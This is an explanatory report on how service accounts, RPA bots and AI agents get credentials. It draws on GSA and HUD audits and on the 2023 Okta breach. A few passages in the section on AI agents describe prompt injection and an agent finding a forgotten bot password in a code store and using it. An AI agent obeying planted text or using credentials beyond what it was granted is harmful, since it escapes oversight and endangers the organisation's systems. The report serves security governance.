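# What software bots and service accounts teach about governing AI agents

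## How bots, service accounts and AI agents get access to systems

Much of the software inside an organisation has to log in to other software. A payroll program reads the personnel database, and a backup program copies files from a dozen systems overnight. Somebody has to create an account, key or token for each program, and security staff call these non-human identities. Organisations have issued them for decades, often in a hurry, and auditors and breach investigators have described what happened to many of them. Organisations now also issue them to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, and it chooses its own sequence of actions to meet a goal stated in ordinary language. An agent that repairs code needs access to the code store, and it gets that access through the same kinds of accounts, keys and tokens as a twenty-year-old backup program.

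### Accounts, credentials and scopes

An account is a system's record of a person or program that may use it, and it consists of a name and a list of permissions. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, used to gain access under that name. When a request arrives, the system checks who is making it (authentication) and what that account may do (authorization), for example whether it may read an invoice, change it or pay it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two checks because they fail differently. A program can prove its identity and still do something nobody meant to permit, because its permissions were set too broadly. A credential's scope is the set of operations and data it allows. Under the rule of least privilege, an account should have only the access its task needs.

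Staff log in with a password and, in many offices, confirm the login on a phone. A program running unattended can't do the second step, so its credential usually has to work alone. Typically the program has a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person, and it reads the password from a file or a protected store. Many programs use an API key instead. An API (application programming interface) is the entry point through which one program sends requests to another, and the key is a long string of characters sent with each request. Surapani and colleagues point out that the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended program from anything else that has a copy of the key. The usual precaution is rotation, which means replacing a credential so that the old one stops working. Someone has to find every program that uses the old key, because any program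 they miss will stop working.

OAuth is a standard that lets one application act in another on a user's or organisation's behalf without knowing the password. If an employee wants a scheduling tool to read her calendar, the tool sends her to the calendar provider's login page, where she signs in and sees the permissions, called scopes, that the tool is requesting. If she agrees, the provider records a grant and issues the tool an access token and a refresh token. The tool presents the access token with each request. This token commonly expires within hours, but the refresh token lasts much longer, and the tool can use it to get new access tokens without asking her again. One click can therefore give an outside company access for months or years, until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes the grant. A thief who copies the refresh token may be able to use it in the same way, though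 many providers also require a secret that belongs to the tool. Scopes are also coarse. For example, "email.send" lets a tool send mail to anyone for any purpose.

Some older office systems have no API, so companies often use robotic process automation (RPA) to work with them. An RPA bot follows fixed rules to operate office software as a person would, by logging in, copying data and filling in forms. Since it works through the same screens as the staff, it needs the same kind of login. Usually, a developer writes and tests the rules, and a custodian in the department that uses the bot is responsible for its account and daily operation. The US General Services Administration divides the roles this way.

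### An invoice bot from creation to neglect

A hypothetical wholesaler wants a bot to copy supplier invoices from a mailbox into its accounting system. The bot only needs to read that mailbox and create draft entries. No existing role in the accounting system allows only this, and building one would take perhaps two weeks, because the developer would have to list every screen the bot uses, send a request to the systems team and test until nothing fails. The existing accounts supervisor role would work the same day, but it also allows its holder to change suppliers' bank details and approve payments. The developer gives the bot the supervisor role, intending to narrow its permissions later. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) describes excessive permission as "the fastest and easiest way to get work done", and notes that some organisations accept the risk for speed.

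A few months later, a colleague needs figures from the accounting system for a month-end summary. He pastes the bot's password into a script and saves the script in the company's shared code store, where anyone with access can read the password. The bot and the script now use the same login, so the accounting system's log records both under the same name. Storing passwords in code is common. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that 23% of the code repositories examined contained exposed secrets such as passwords and API keys.

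Then the custodian moves to the purchasing department. Her successor takes over the invoices but doesn't know about the bot's account. A year later the firm asks its suppliers to enter their invoices through a website, and somebody switches off the bot's schedule without closing its login. The login is now an orphaned credential, one that still works although its purpose has ended or nobody is responsible for it, and it can still approve payments. An administrator who noticed it might well leave it alone in case a forgotten script depends on it. Microsoft gives this as a reason why credentials written into code are hard to remove.

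If the custodian had left the firm, the personnel department would have entered her last day, and that entry would have prompted someone to stop her pay, collect her badge and close her login. Firms sometimes miss a step, but the recorded date starts the process. When the bot was retired, there was no personnel entry to start it. Microsoft draws the same contrast between staff and contractors, whose start and end dates are recorded in several company systems, and programs, whose identities gradually fall out of use.

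Cabra (2025) reports in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* that 7.5% of non-human identities in the cloud environments of customers of Entro, a security company, were between five and ten years old, and that more than 2% of active secrets were over ten. The median employee, by comparison, stays in a job for 3.9 years. Old secrets are harder to excuse than old accounts. An old account may have a new key and an attentive owner, but a ten-year-old secret has not been rotated in ten years.

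Across hundreds of small processes, this leads to sprawl, the growth of accounts and credentials beyond those an organisation lists or reviews. Sprawl can happen without an attacker or great carelessness. The wholesaler's developer saved two weeks and the colleague saved an afternoon, but the people who bore the consequences did not know that the login existed.

### What an AI agent adds

Suppose the wholesaler now gives the job to an AI agent. The bot's developer had to write down each step, but the agent receives a goal, such as getting this month's invoices into the accounts and sorting out any that do not match, and works out the steps itself. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) argues that this is what separates agents from RPA.

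This makes permissions harder to set. Each step an agent takes depends on what it found in the previous one, so nobody can list in advance everything it will need. Whoever sets up the access must either grant more than most runs require or accept that the agent will sometimes get stuck. Even the developer of the invoice bot, who knew every step, took the broad role. An agent's access can also grow without any change to its program. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains tools for email, files or payments, and they recommend a new approval whenever that happens. And because an agent reads emails and documents to decide what to do, it is open to prompt injection, in which someone places text in that material and the agent treats it as an instruction.

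An agent may have its own account. This is effectively a service account and also needs an owner and an end date, but the log shows which program acted, and an administrator can close the account without affecting anyone else. In a 2026 survey of more than 900 executives and technical staff, cited by Kurtz and Krawiecka, only 22% of teams treated agents as independent identities, and 45.6% relied on shared API keys to authenticate agents to each other.

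Many agents work instead through a user's delegated access, usually an OAuth grant. The agent can then do whatever the grant's scopes allow in the user's mailbox or files, and depending on the system, the log may not show whether she or the agent sent a message. If she stops using the agent, the grant remains until it expires or someone revokes it.

The last way an agent can get access is through credentials that happen to be within its reach. An agent running on a programmer's laptop can often read the files there, and those files may include keys that other programs use. Whoever lets the agent read those files also gives it the keys, without having decided to. If the wholesaler's agent could search the code store, it could find the invoice bot's old password in the month-end script, and the accounting system would accept it. Surapani and colleagues call an agent a "shadow agent" if the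 organisation has never registered it and it works through people's grants, shared keys or locally stored credentials. The system it connects to may receive only a generic key, and then nobody can trace the action to an agent or to the person who started it.

### The published ratios

Figures for the number of non-human identities per person vary widely, and most come from companies that sell products for managing those identities. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) gives 10 to one. The identity-security company CyberArk (2022) announced 45 to one, and Business Wire's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) gives the company's figure three years later as 82 to one. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives 144 to one, up from 92 to one a year earlier. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026)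 has the newest figure, 109 to one, which includes AI agents. Sysdig (2025) put the highest figure, 40,000 to one, in the headline of a press release.

These ratios measure different things. Microsoft based its ratio of 10 software identities to one human identity on more than 500 risk assessments of cloud systems. It counted virtual machines, apps, services, containers and scripts as software, and included customers and external partners as well as employees in the human count. A firm whose customers log in to its systems could therefore show a low ratio even if it had many service accounts. Microsoft's 2024 report again gave 10 to one, with 50 to one for small and medium-sized businesses, but the totals printed beside those ratios are 174.3 million workload identities (its term for the identities of software) and 34.5 million human ones, or about five to one. Microsoft may have averaged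 the ratios of individual organisations, which can give a different result from dividing one total by the other.

CyberArk's figure of 45 comes from a survey of 1,750 people, according to its *Identity Security*, and Palo Alto Networks surveyed 2,930 security leaders. Survey answers are a different kind of evidence from a count of accounts. CyberArk and Microsoft also count different things. The machine identities in CyberArk's *2025 State of Machine Identity Security Report* (2025) include API keys and the digital certificates that websites and connected devices use to prove what they are. A web service with one certificate and three keys could therefore count four times, whereas Microsoft would count it once.

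Entro did count identities, but among its own customers, and its *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025) lists possible bias from that customer base among its limitations. In SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1*, Entro's chief executive, Itzik Alvas, called the rise in the ratio of non-human to human identities from 92:1 to 144:1 "a seismic shift in how risk scales". The ratio rose 56%, yet Cabra puts the growth in non-human identities at 44%. Both figures can hold if the number of people fell by about 8%, or if the customers or the averaging method changed between the two years, but neither explanation would amount to the shift Alvas described.

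The 40,000 figure looks like an arithmetic error. Sysdig found an average of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organisation, a ratio of about 45 to one, and 40,000 is roughly the difference between the two averages. Extreme counts also skewed the averages. Crystal Morin, who wrote the report, explained in Last Week in AWS's *The Current State of Cloud Security with Crystal Morin* that one organisation had 1.6 million machine identities, most of them with no permissions and so probably little risk. Microsoft's Azure cloud inflated the number of users by counting an employee again for each application she opened, so one person who opened six Office programs counted as seven users. Without the 11% of organisations that had such extreme counts, Sysdig's averages fell to 152 users and 5,330 service accounts, or 35 to one. Nearly 15% of the organisations had no user accounts in the cloud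 at all, probably because their staff log in through a separate sign-on service. Sysdig regards that as good practice, but it raises the ratio.

Kurtz and Krawiecka cite ratios of 17, 20, 96 and 144 non-human identities per person, and write that independent research programmes "have converged on a consistent picture". The sources agree that non-human identities outnumber people, but they disagree widely on by how much, since the highest ratio is more than eight times the lowest. Even an accurate ratio would be poor evidence of risk. A hundred accounts that can each read one file, with credentials that expire within the hour, may endanger a firm less than a single invoice bot with a supervisor's rights. An administrator who splits one broad account into ten narrow ones, as least privilege recommends, raises the ratio but reduces the harm any one account can do.

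Sysdig's claim that machine identities are 7.5 times riskier than human ones has a similar weakness. It compares the 60% of organisations that had at least one risky service account with the 8% that had at least one risky user, and it defines "risky" differently for each. An organisation with 45 times as many service accounts as users is more likely to have a risky service account than a risky user, even if each service account is no riskier than each user.

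Direct measures of neglect are more useful, though these too come from vendors. In a survey for Sophos' *State of Identity Security Report 2026* (2026), 34% of organisations said they regularly rotate or audit service accounts and other non-human identities. Microsoft found in 2023 that more than 80% of workload identities had used none of their permissions for 90 days. A year later it reported 40%, and attributed part of the drop to its own permissions tool. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which draws on thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that old keys have become more common in two of the three large clouds. Among accounts with active long-lived keys, the share with a key more than three years old rose between 2023 and 2026 from 20% to 30% for Amazon's IAM users, a type of cloud account that can belong to a person or a program, and from about 17% to 29% for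 Google Cloud service accounts. For applications registered with Microsoft's identity service, the share peaked at about 17% in 2024 and has since fallen to about 13%.

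## US government audits of software bots

The vendors' surveys cover thousands of organisations but seldom explain why somebody left a particular account open. Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside US federal agencies, cover far fewer organisations but can examine each in more depth, because they can read internal policies, request access records and interview the people responsible. Two have examined RPA bots closely, one at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, and one at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

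### The federal rules

In August 2018 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-18-23, *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work*, which told agencies to move staff time from repetitive administration to more useful work and named RPA as one way to do so. Twenty-four major agencies had to name a senior official for the effort and report progress twice a year, measured where feasible in staff hours shifted to high-value work. Otherwise, they could report cost savings or the number of pages of reporting they had eliminated. An agency with bots therefore had a reason to estimate the hours the bots saved.

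Nine months later, OMB's *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (2019), or M-19-17, addressed the bots' identities. Much of the memo concerns the identity cards and logins of employees and contractors, but one paragraph covers devices, "non-person entities" (the government's name for non-human identities) and automated technologies such as RPA tools and AI. Agencies must keep each such identity "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed across the agency", and must have a way to attach, update, revoke and destroy its credentials.

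On an ordinary reading, an identity is distinguishable if someone looking at a log can tell the bot from its custodian and from other programs, and auditable if an outsider can reconstruct what the bot did from the records. The wholesaler's invoice bot stopped being distinguishable when a colleague pasted its password into a second script. The paragraph is short and leaves the method to the agencies. GSA formalised its RPA programme in June 2019 and HUD put its first bot into use in February 2020, so both agencies had the rule almost from the start.

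GSA later gave more detailed advice in its *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), which it wrote with a committee of federal security officials and last revised in April 2025. The playbook defines a "digital worker" as software that does a task much as a human user would and that uses AI or some other autonomous decision-making. (A bot that only follows fixed rules fits the first half of the definition better than the second, though M-19-17 plainly covers it.) GSA describes two practices that cause trouble. Some agencies put digital workers through the process they use for staff, which required details such as the location of a program's work station but had no field for its custodian's name. Others ran them on service, system or group accounts, because the team building them lacked the ability or authority to give a program an individual account. Using these accounts made digital workers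 harder to tell apart from other software.

GSA's remedy starts by assigning two named people to each digital worker. A sponsor, who must be a federal employee, is responsible for compliance. A custodian, who may be a contractor, changes the digital worker's passwords and monitors its inputs and outputs. The agency stores both names with the account, and both people confirm their responsibility every year, or every six months for the riskiest digital workers. When the work ends, the agency should remove the access everywhere, disable the accounts, update the identity record and document these steps. Under this scheme, the wholesaler's bot would have had a defined point at which its access should end.

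Whether a digital worker gets any of this depends on a score. The agency adds up points for six factors, including the data the worker handles, the effect of its output and the kind of account it needs. A total of 35 or less counts as low impact, and the agency may then decide that the digital worker needs no identity of its own. If a federal office scored the invoice bot, it would get 10 points for running unattended, 5 for handling ordinary operational data, 5 for staying on the internal network, 5 for affecting only internal business, 10 for using a standard account and 0 for not acting on conclusions of its own. The total of 35 would make it low impact. The score would be the same whether the account could only draft an invoice or could also approve a payment, because the scale distinguishes only between standard and administrator accounts. Autonomy also adds little to the score, since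 a digital worker that acts on its own conclusions without human review gets 10 points for doing so, out of a possible 250.

The playbook is also only advice. GSA uses "shall" in parts of the current version to describe what organisations must do, but adds a disclaimer that it should not be read as official policy or mandated action.

### Monitoring that nobody did

GSA was as well placed as any agency to manage bots. Besides the playbook, it had its own security policy for bots and had founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice in 2019, which now has more than 1,400 members from over 100 departments and agencies. By December 2022 it had 119 active bots and had retired another 24. One group in its technology office built bots for that office, and the Chief Financial Officer's staff built them for the rest of the agency.

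GSA's Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG) audited the agency's bot programme from October 2022 to March 2024 and published the results that August in *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). The auditors mostly tested GSA against its own rules. They found that the programme had not followed those rules, and that its managers had responded to several of the failures by deleting or weakening the rule involved.

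The bot policy of March 2020 set three monitoring duties. The first was baseline monitoring, meant to alert managers if a bot accessed, read, wrote or moved more data than GSA had authorised. The programme never developed this capability. It should be feasible with RPA, since a bot that copies 200 records every night has no reason to read 20,000. It would be harder with an AI agent, because its steps change from one run to the next and a monitor would have much less to compare them against.

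The policy also required custodians to review their bots' activity logs every week for errors in logic or processing. For almost three years they could not do this, because nobody had given them access to the logs.

Finally, the programme had to review each bot's security controls and activities once a year and approve it for continued use, but it did not complete these reviews. The reviews were probably the most useful of the duties for dealing with leftover access, because whoever decides whether to keep a bot has to find out whether anyone still needs it.

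Programme managers and staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should not have been in the policy. The security manager for GSA's RPA systems said they would remove or modify those requirements. In February 2023, four months into the audit, GSA published a revised policy that no longer required baseline monitoring, weekly log reviews or annual reviews. Its Chief Information Security Officer had approved the revision.

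There is a reasonable case for deleting a rule that nobody follows. Weekly reviews for 119 bots come to more than 6,000 a year, and with that many to do, reviewers can easily end up signing forms without checking anything. Such a rule can also mislead people. A payroll system's owner who read the old policy would have assumed that somebody was looking at the bots' logs, and might have let a bot into the system on that basis.

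This defence does not cover the annual reviews, which would have come to about ten a month. GSA could also have fixed the problem with the logs more simply by letting custodians see them. GSA OIG objected mainly to how GSA made the decision. Managers changed the rules in response to the auditors' questions, without first working out what monitoring the bots needed. A later auditor testing the programme against the revised policy could have found nothing wrong on these points, even though removing the duties had not helped anyone understand what the bots were doing.

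### Security plans without bots

Each federal system has a security plan that describes its controls and, under GSA's rules, every flow of data in and out. GSA's bot policy required each plan to list the bots that used the system and to explain, among other things, whether a bot logged in under its own name or its custodian's, how its privileges differed from the custodian's, and when its password changed. The plan could show a system's owner that a bot has more access than it needs. If the plan omits a bot, the people who assess the system's defences may not know to test its account.

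The auditors chose 20 of the 119 active bots and found that they used 16 systems. None of the systems' 16 security plans met the bot policy. Seven did not mention bots, and ten did not list or authorise the non-person accounts that GSA used to run the bots.

After GSA learned of these gaps from the audit, it changed the requirement to update the plans into "suggested actions". The security manager for the RPA systems said system staff should update the controls at their own discretion and only if necessary. The policy had made the RPA programme responsible for ensuring that the updates happened, but the security manager and a colleague said this was outside the programme's responsibilities, resources and authority.

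This disagreement is common with shared software. The system staff owned the plans but did not necessarily know which bots were logging in. The RPA programme knew which bots used which systems, and GSA OIG concluded that it was best placed to supply the information. The security manager and the Chief Information Security Officer later agreed that the programme should at least track whether the updates were made.

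The auditors picked the 20 bots by judgment, not at random, and they warn that the results cannot be projected to all GSA systems that bots use. The warning matters less than usual here because there were only 21 such systems. Even if the other five plans had been in perfect order, 76% of the total would still have failed. The more important limit is that the auditors checked documents and gave no count of bots whose permissions were too broad. Their result shows that GSA could not have relied on its plans to find such bots, but not how many there were.

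### Access that outlived the bots

Custodians and developers had access to the bots and to the systems and data behind them, which included personal, financial and procurement information. They no longer needed that access once GSA retired a bot. GSA had assigned 56 custodians to its 24 retired bots, and it removed access for only one within 14 days, the limit that the auditors took from GSA's access policy. Two custodians of a bot that handled Social Security numbers kept their access for more than four months after GSA retired it. Seven custodians of another bot with similar data kept theirs for almost ten months. Eight custodians still had access to a retired bot when the auditors checked, and the programme then promptly removed their access.

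According to the programme's director, GSA had also not removed the 13 developers' access to any of these retired bots or the associated systems.

The director said that nobody had considered how to retire bots when setting up the programme. Staff stayed when the bots were retired, so the personnel records had no leaving date to prompt an account manager to act.

The programme also kept poor records of removing access. For three custodians, it could not produce any document confirming the removal, and only some of the documents it did produce named the custodians. Managers said they had requested the removals informally and acknowledged the need to document such requests. Even where somebody had removed access on time, a later administrator might have had to investigate the account again to confirm this.

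These figures cover all 24 retired bots rather than a sample. They count people who kept access after a bot's retirement, not bot accounts that stayed open, so they are not strictly a count of orphaned credentials. The auditors describe a risk of exposure and report no case in which anyone misused the leftover access. The RPA evidence in this audit and in HUD's concerns controls, so it can show how access comes to outlast its purpose but not how often attackers exploit it.

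### GSA's reply and what it has fixed

GSA's Chief Financial Officer and Chief Information Officer agreed with all seven recommendations but only part of the finding. They objected first to a warning in the audit's introduction that a bot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA answered that its controls made such a deletion "technically impossible", and that a bot could not delete or overwrite data "unless specifically programmed to do so". The auditors replied that the warning was background, not a finding, and that they had based it on a guide from the Community of Practice, which GSA had founded. The guide described the danger of flawed logic running through batches of tens of thousands of transactions. GSA's second statement misses that part of the danger, because a bot with flawed logic is still doing what somebody programmed it to do.

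GSA defended deleting the monitoring duties, writing that its updates "ensured bots operate securely initially and on an ongoing basis". The auditors disagreed and repeated that GSA had eliminated requirements as they pointed out each failure. GSA did agree to restore the security plan requirement it had just removed.

GSA had a better argument about leftover access. It pointed out that its policy allows 14 days to notify account managers that someone no longer needs an account, but sets no deadline for removing the access. The auditors describe the policy the same way in one passage, yet they counted every removal after 14 days as late. A more generous deadline might reduce the 55 late removals, though the audit gives too few dates to say by how many. GSA would still have no excuse for delays of four and ten months, for the eight custodians who still had access, or for the developers' leftover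 access. GSA added that it disabled retired bots promptly, which reduced the risk. Disabling a bot stops it from running but does not remove a developer's login to the system the bot used.

In June 2023, during the audit, the programme set a 30-day deadline for removing custodians' access after a bot was retired. The auditors noted that the deadline did not match the access policy, that GSA had not added it to the bot policy and that it did not cover developers.

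GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) and GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) list the same four of the seven recommendations as open. These are the latest accounts of GSA's progress, and they run to the end of March 2026.

| No. | What the auditors recommended | Status, 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess the whole bot policy, including whether its monitoring is well designed and in place | Open |
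| 2 | Create oversight that enforces the policy | Open |
| 3 | Require updated security plans as part of approving a bot | No longer listed as open |
| 4 | Check every plan for a system that bots use, to see whether it covers their access | Open |
| 5 | Have system owners consider updating security controls when GSA approves a bot | No longer listed as open |
| 6 | Check the same plans for controls that need updating | Open |
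| 7 | Create a process for removing custodians' and developers' access | No longer listed as open |

GSA expected to finish the open items by July 2025 but has moved the date to 31 August 2026. The three recommendations no longer listed as open all asked for new procedures. Two of the remaining four ask GSA to review the plans of systems that bots already use. The auditors counted 21 such systems, and GSA had not completed that review almost twenty months after the audit. New procedures are easier to produce because they apply to future bots and do not require anyone to investigate existing ones. The first recommendation is also open, so the assessment the auditors wanted before GSA changed its monitoring rules was still incomplete three years after the change.

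### The hours the bots saved

GSA's inspector general had already questioned the programme's claimed savings in a November 2023 audit. In its financial report for 2020, GSA stated that more than 70 bots allowed it to "reclaim more than 240,000 work hours every year". That is an average of up to 3,400 hours a bot, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. The inspector general found that GSA had not checked the hours with the people who used the bots, and called the claim inaccurate and unreliable. GSA had not tracked the cost of its bots either, so it could not tell whether they saved money.

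GSA has since dealt with this. The auditors had asked for an objective way to measure the hours saved and a record of each bot's development costs. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) reports that the inspector general's staff examined the finance office's documents, ran limited tests and found its corrective action appropriate. The review resolves the savings issue but does not address the security recommendations.

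Such estimates can be far too high, as HUD's was. Its Chief Information Officer's staff reported that, as of March 2022, 14 bots were in use and saving 13,644 hours of work a year. The department's inspector general asked the offices that were supposed to be using them. HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) reports that seven bots were in use and saved about 1,015 hours, or 7% of the reported figure. Of the other seven, the offices had abandoned two without ever using them and had not yet started using three. The last two ran as part of other bots' work, so HUD had counted them twice.

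HUD credited one bot with saving 9,100 hours a year by summarising reports on unspent commitments, which was two-thirds of the reported total. The bot took about three years to build, and by then staff had processed the transactions by hand. The office thought it might save 952 hours if it was needed in future. Another bot's expected saving fell from 2,100 hours to 24 after HUD cut back what it would do. Both original estimates stayed in the total because nobody measured what happened afterwards.

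HUD's bots were expensive for what they delivered, although HUD could supply only partial cost figures. It spent at least $489,885 on a bot to remind employees about overdue security training. HUD expected this bot to save 100 hours a year, but it was not in use at the time of the evaluation. A bot that reassigned employees' roles in a computer system cost at least $408,238, which HUD OIG put at about $250 for each hour saved, assuming five years of use. On the same assumption, the training bot would cost almost $1,000 for each hour saved. HUD spent at least $104,811 on a third bot, for emailing grant recipients, before officials decided that it offered no real advantage over the mail-merge function they already had.

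HUD OIG cited GSA's reported savings of 430,000 hours a year from more than 100 bots to show what HUD might have achieved, but said in a footnote that it had not tested the number. Nine months later, GSA's inspector general rejected GSA's earlier claim of 240,000 hours. This makes the larger figure a weak benchmark, though it doesn't prove it wrong. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service had built nearly as many bots and reported saving about 65,000 hours in total.

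These audits assessed value for money, but the missing information also matters for security. HUD's technology office did not know that other offices had stopped using two of the bots, or that a third was doing live work in an environment meant for development and testing. An office that does not know a bot is no longer used will not think to close its login. A bot's users are usually the first to know that it has become useless, but neither agency had asked them.

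### HUD's logs and logins

HUD also had written guidelines for developers, which explained least privilege and warned of "privilege creep", in which people gradually collect access they no longer need. The guidelines had no procedure for checking who had access or for removing it. HUD OIG found one person who had received access to test a bot and still had it more than two years after HUD abandoned the project. Another had kept access for almost a year without needing it. The evaluators did not test every user, so these cases do not show how common the problem was.

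HUD could not easily have found such cases itself. The first access list it gave the evaluators did not show that five users could change files on the host machine. During a demonstration, one user opened an environment not listed among their permissions. A reviewer comparing the list with people's jobs would have approved permissions that did not match their actual access.

HUD's RPA software could collect every bot's logs in one place, but HUD was not storing them, and neither its officials nor the contractor who administered the system knew this. GSA had logs, but its custodians had no access to them. HUD's policy, like GSA's, called for annual assessments of the bots, but HUD did not carry them out. HUD had only two federal employees assigned to the programme, both with other work to do, and in March 2022 it let its main RPA contract lapse. It was discussing letting individual offices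 build their own bots with limited central oversight, which would have spread the work among people who knew less about the rules.

HUD did not dispute the findings. According to Federal Times, officials said the Chief Information Officer and her team had made changes since the programme began, but the department gave no further details when asked how it would deal with its staff shortage. The evaluators recommended that HUD capture and monitor central logs, review access periodically, and draw up realistic plans for the programme.

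Their other recommendation concerned whose login a bot should use. HUD's guidelines required an "attended" bot, one that an employee starts and stays with while it works, to log in as that employee. One such bot instead logged in to a database with a machine ID, a credential that did not belong to the person running it. The database would record a search under the machine ID, so nobody could readily tell from the record which employee had run the search. The employee might also see information that her own login would not have let her see. HUD said that the bot was older than the guidelines and that staff should avoid this arrangement, but it had not changed the bot by the time of the evaluation.

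HUD OIG recommended that attended bots use the employee's credentials. This limits the bot to what the employee may see and makes her answerable for the search, but the database cannot distinguish her actions from the bot's, which is hard to reconcile with OMB's requirement for a distinguishable identity. An AI agent working through an employee's OAuth grant raises the same problem. If the bot has a separate account, its actions are identifiable, but the records don't show which employee was responsible unless the system also logs who started the run. GSA's bot policy allowed either arrangement if the system's security plan explained which one applied, but none of the 16 plans GSA's auditors reviewed met that policy.

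## Okta and Cloudflare, 2023: a service account and tokens nobody replaced

The inspectors general found leftover access but reported no misuse of it. In autumn 2023 an intruder misused a program's account at Okta, a company that manages logins for other organisations. The intruder then used material from Okta to get into Cloudflare, an Okta customer that delivers and protects other companies' websites. Both companies published detailed reports, as did two other Okta customers the intruder attacked.

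### The Okta service account

When a customer reports a fault, Okta's support staff may ask for a recording of the customer's browser traffic (a HAR file). David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, warned in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023) that these files can contain session tokens. A website issues a session token when a user logs in, so that she doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token can act as her until it expires, often without her password or phone.

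Okta kept the files in a support system separate from its login service. A service account in that system could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to Chrome on a work laptop with a personal Google profile, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, concluded that the intruder had most likely compromised the employee's personal Google account or a personal device. This is an inference from where Okta found the password, since nobody has described the theft.

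The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's total, which KrebsOnSecurity (2023) put at more than 18,000. Tokens in the files allowed the intruder to take over sessions at five of the 134 customers. Okta later found that the intruder had also downloaded, on the first day, a list of everyone who used the support system. *October Customer Support Security Incident* (Bradbury, 2023) disclosed this in late November. The list covered nearly all Okta's customers, though for 99.6% of the people on it the only contact details were a name and an email address.

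### A log search that missed the downloads

1Password, which makes a password manager, noticed first. On 29 September, one of its IT employees received an email about a list of administrators they had not requested. The company's internal *Security Incident report* (2023) traced the request to a session recorded in a HAR file that the employee had recently uploaded to Okta.

1Password told Okta the same day. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, and Okta's logs seemed to support this because they showed no one opening the file until after the attack. 1Password tested the logging by downloading the file from the support case, and the logs recorded the download. Malware on the employee's laptop then became 1Password's leading theory too, although a scan of the laptop found nothing.

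For 14 days, Okta's investigators missed downloads that the system had recorded. They had started from the support cases and checked the log entries linked to them. Opening a file from a support case created a log entry tied to that file, but the intruder had gone directly to the system's Files tab, which created a different type of entry with a different record ID.

The next warning came from BeyondTrust, a security company. On 2 October one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request, and within 30 minutes an intruder was using the session token inside it. BeyondTrust allowed administrators into its Okta console only from devices it managed, which kept the intruder out of the console (BeyondTrust, 2023). Okta's API had fewer restrictions, so the intruder used it to create an account named "svc_network_backup", which imitated BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust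 spotted the account and disabled it immediately, but a company that had lost track of its service accounts might have missed it.

That day, BeyondTrust told Okta it suspected a breach in Okta's support organisation, and it kept pressing. BeyondTrust's chief technology officer, Marc Maiffret, said in TechTarget's *Okta customer support system breached via stolen credentials* that the logs Okta supplied lacked requests BeyondTrust had made. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an internet address the intruder had used. Okta searched for that address, found the service account on 16 October and disabled it the next day, 18 days after 1Password's report.

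Okta's investigators made two further discoveries late. The logs they first examined omitted the intruder's final hours, and on 19 October they found more stolen files in the complete version. They also missed the list of users at first because they had recreated the intruder's report with its filters on, and they didn't notice until November that the intruder's file was much larger than theirs. Unlike GSA's custodians, Okta's investigators could read the logs, but they didn't know which entries each action would produce. Stroz Friedberg, a forensics firm that Okta hired, later found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had by then reported.

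### Why a password was enough

KrebsOnSecurity cites Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, who inferred that the Okta account had no second login factor because a program cannot supply one. His explanation fits what happened, but it remains an inference because Bradbury's root-cause report does not mention a second factor. Chrome usually saves a password when somebody types it into a login page, however, so a person had probably logged in to this account by hand. Okta might have been able to block such logins without disturbing whatever program the account was for.

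Goodin suggested limiting which internet addresses the account could log in from and regularly rotating service account credentials. The address limit looks like the stronger remedy here, because most of the addresses Okta published for the intruder belonged to commercial VPN services, which a short list of approved addresses would have excluded. Rotation would have helped only if Okta had changed the password between its theft and the intruder's first use of it, and nobody knows how long that interval was.

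Okta disabled the account, stopped staff from signing in to Chrome with personal Google profiles on work laptops, and added monitoring to the support system. It also let customers require administrators to log in again if their network changes. Bradbury's list of remedies does not include a limit on where service accounts may log in from.

Other organisations have the same weakness. In *Practical MFA for the Enterprise*, Stock (2026) found hundreds of active service accounts with no authentication controls at one large North American organisation. The organisation had more than 500 registered applications, and a quarter of them had long-lived secrets. Stock's remedy was to disable the unused identities and then apply access policies to the rest according to risk. These policies are meant to make up for the missing second factor, and an AI agent running unattended under its own account would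 need them for the same reason.

### Four credentials left in place

On 18 October, a day after Okta disabled the service account, the intruder entered Cloudflare's Okta system with a session token from a Cloudflare employee's support ticket. Okta had already revoked the tokens in the stolen files it knew about. Cloudflare's file was probably among those missing from Okta's earlier logs, because Okta found those files on 19 October and identified Cloudflare as a target the same day.

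Cloudflare detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, reported that the intruder compromised two employee accounts but that Cloudflare contained the attack "before the threat-actors were able to establish persistence". They also wrote that Okta was first warned by BeyondTrust, on 2 October, but Okta's later timeline corrects this.

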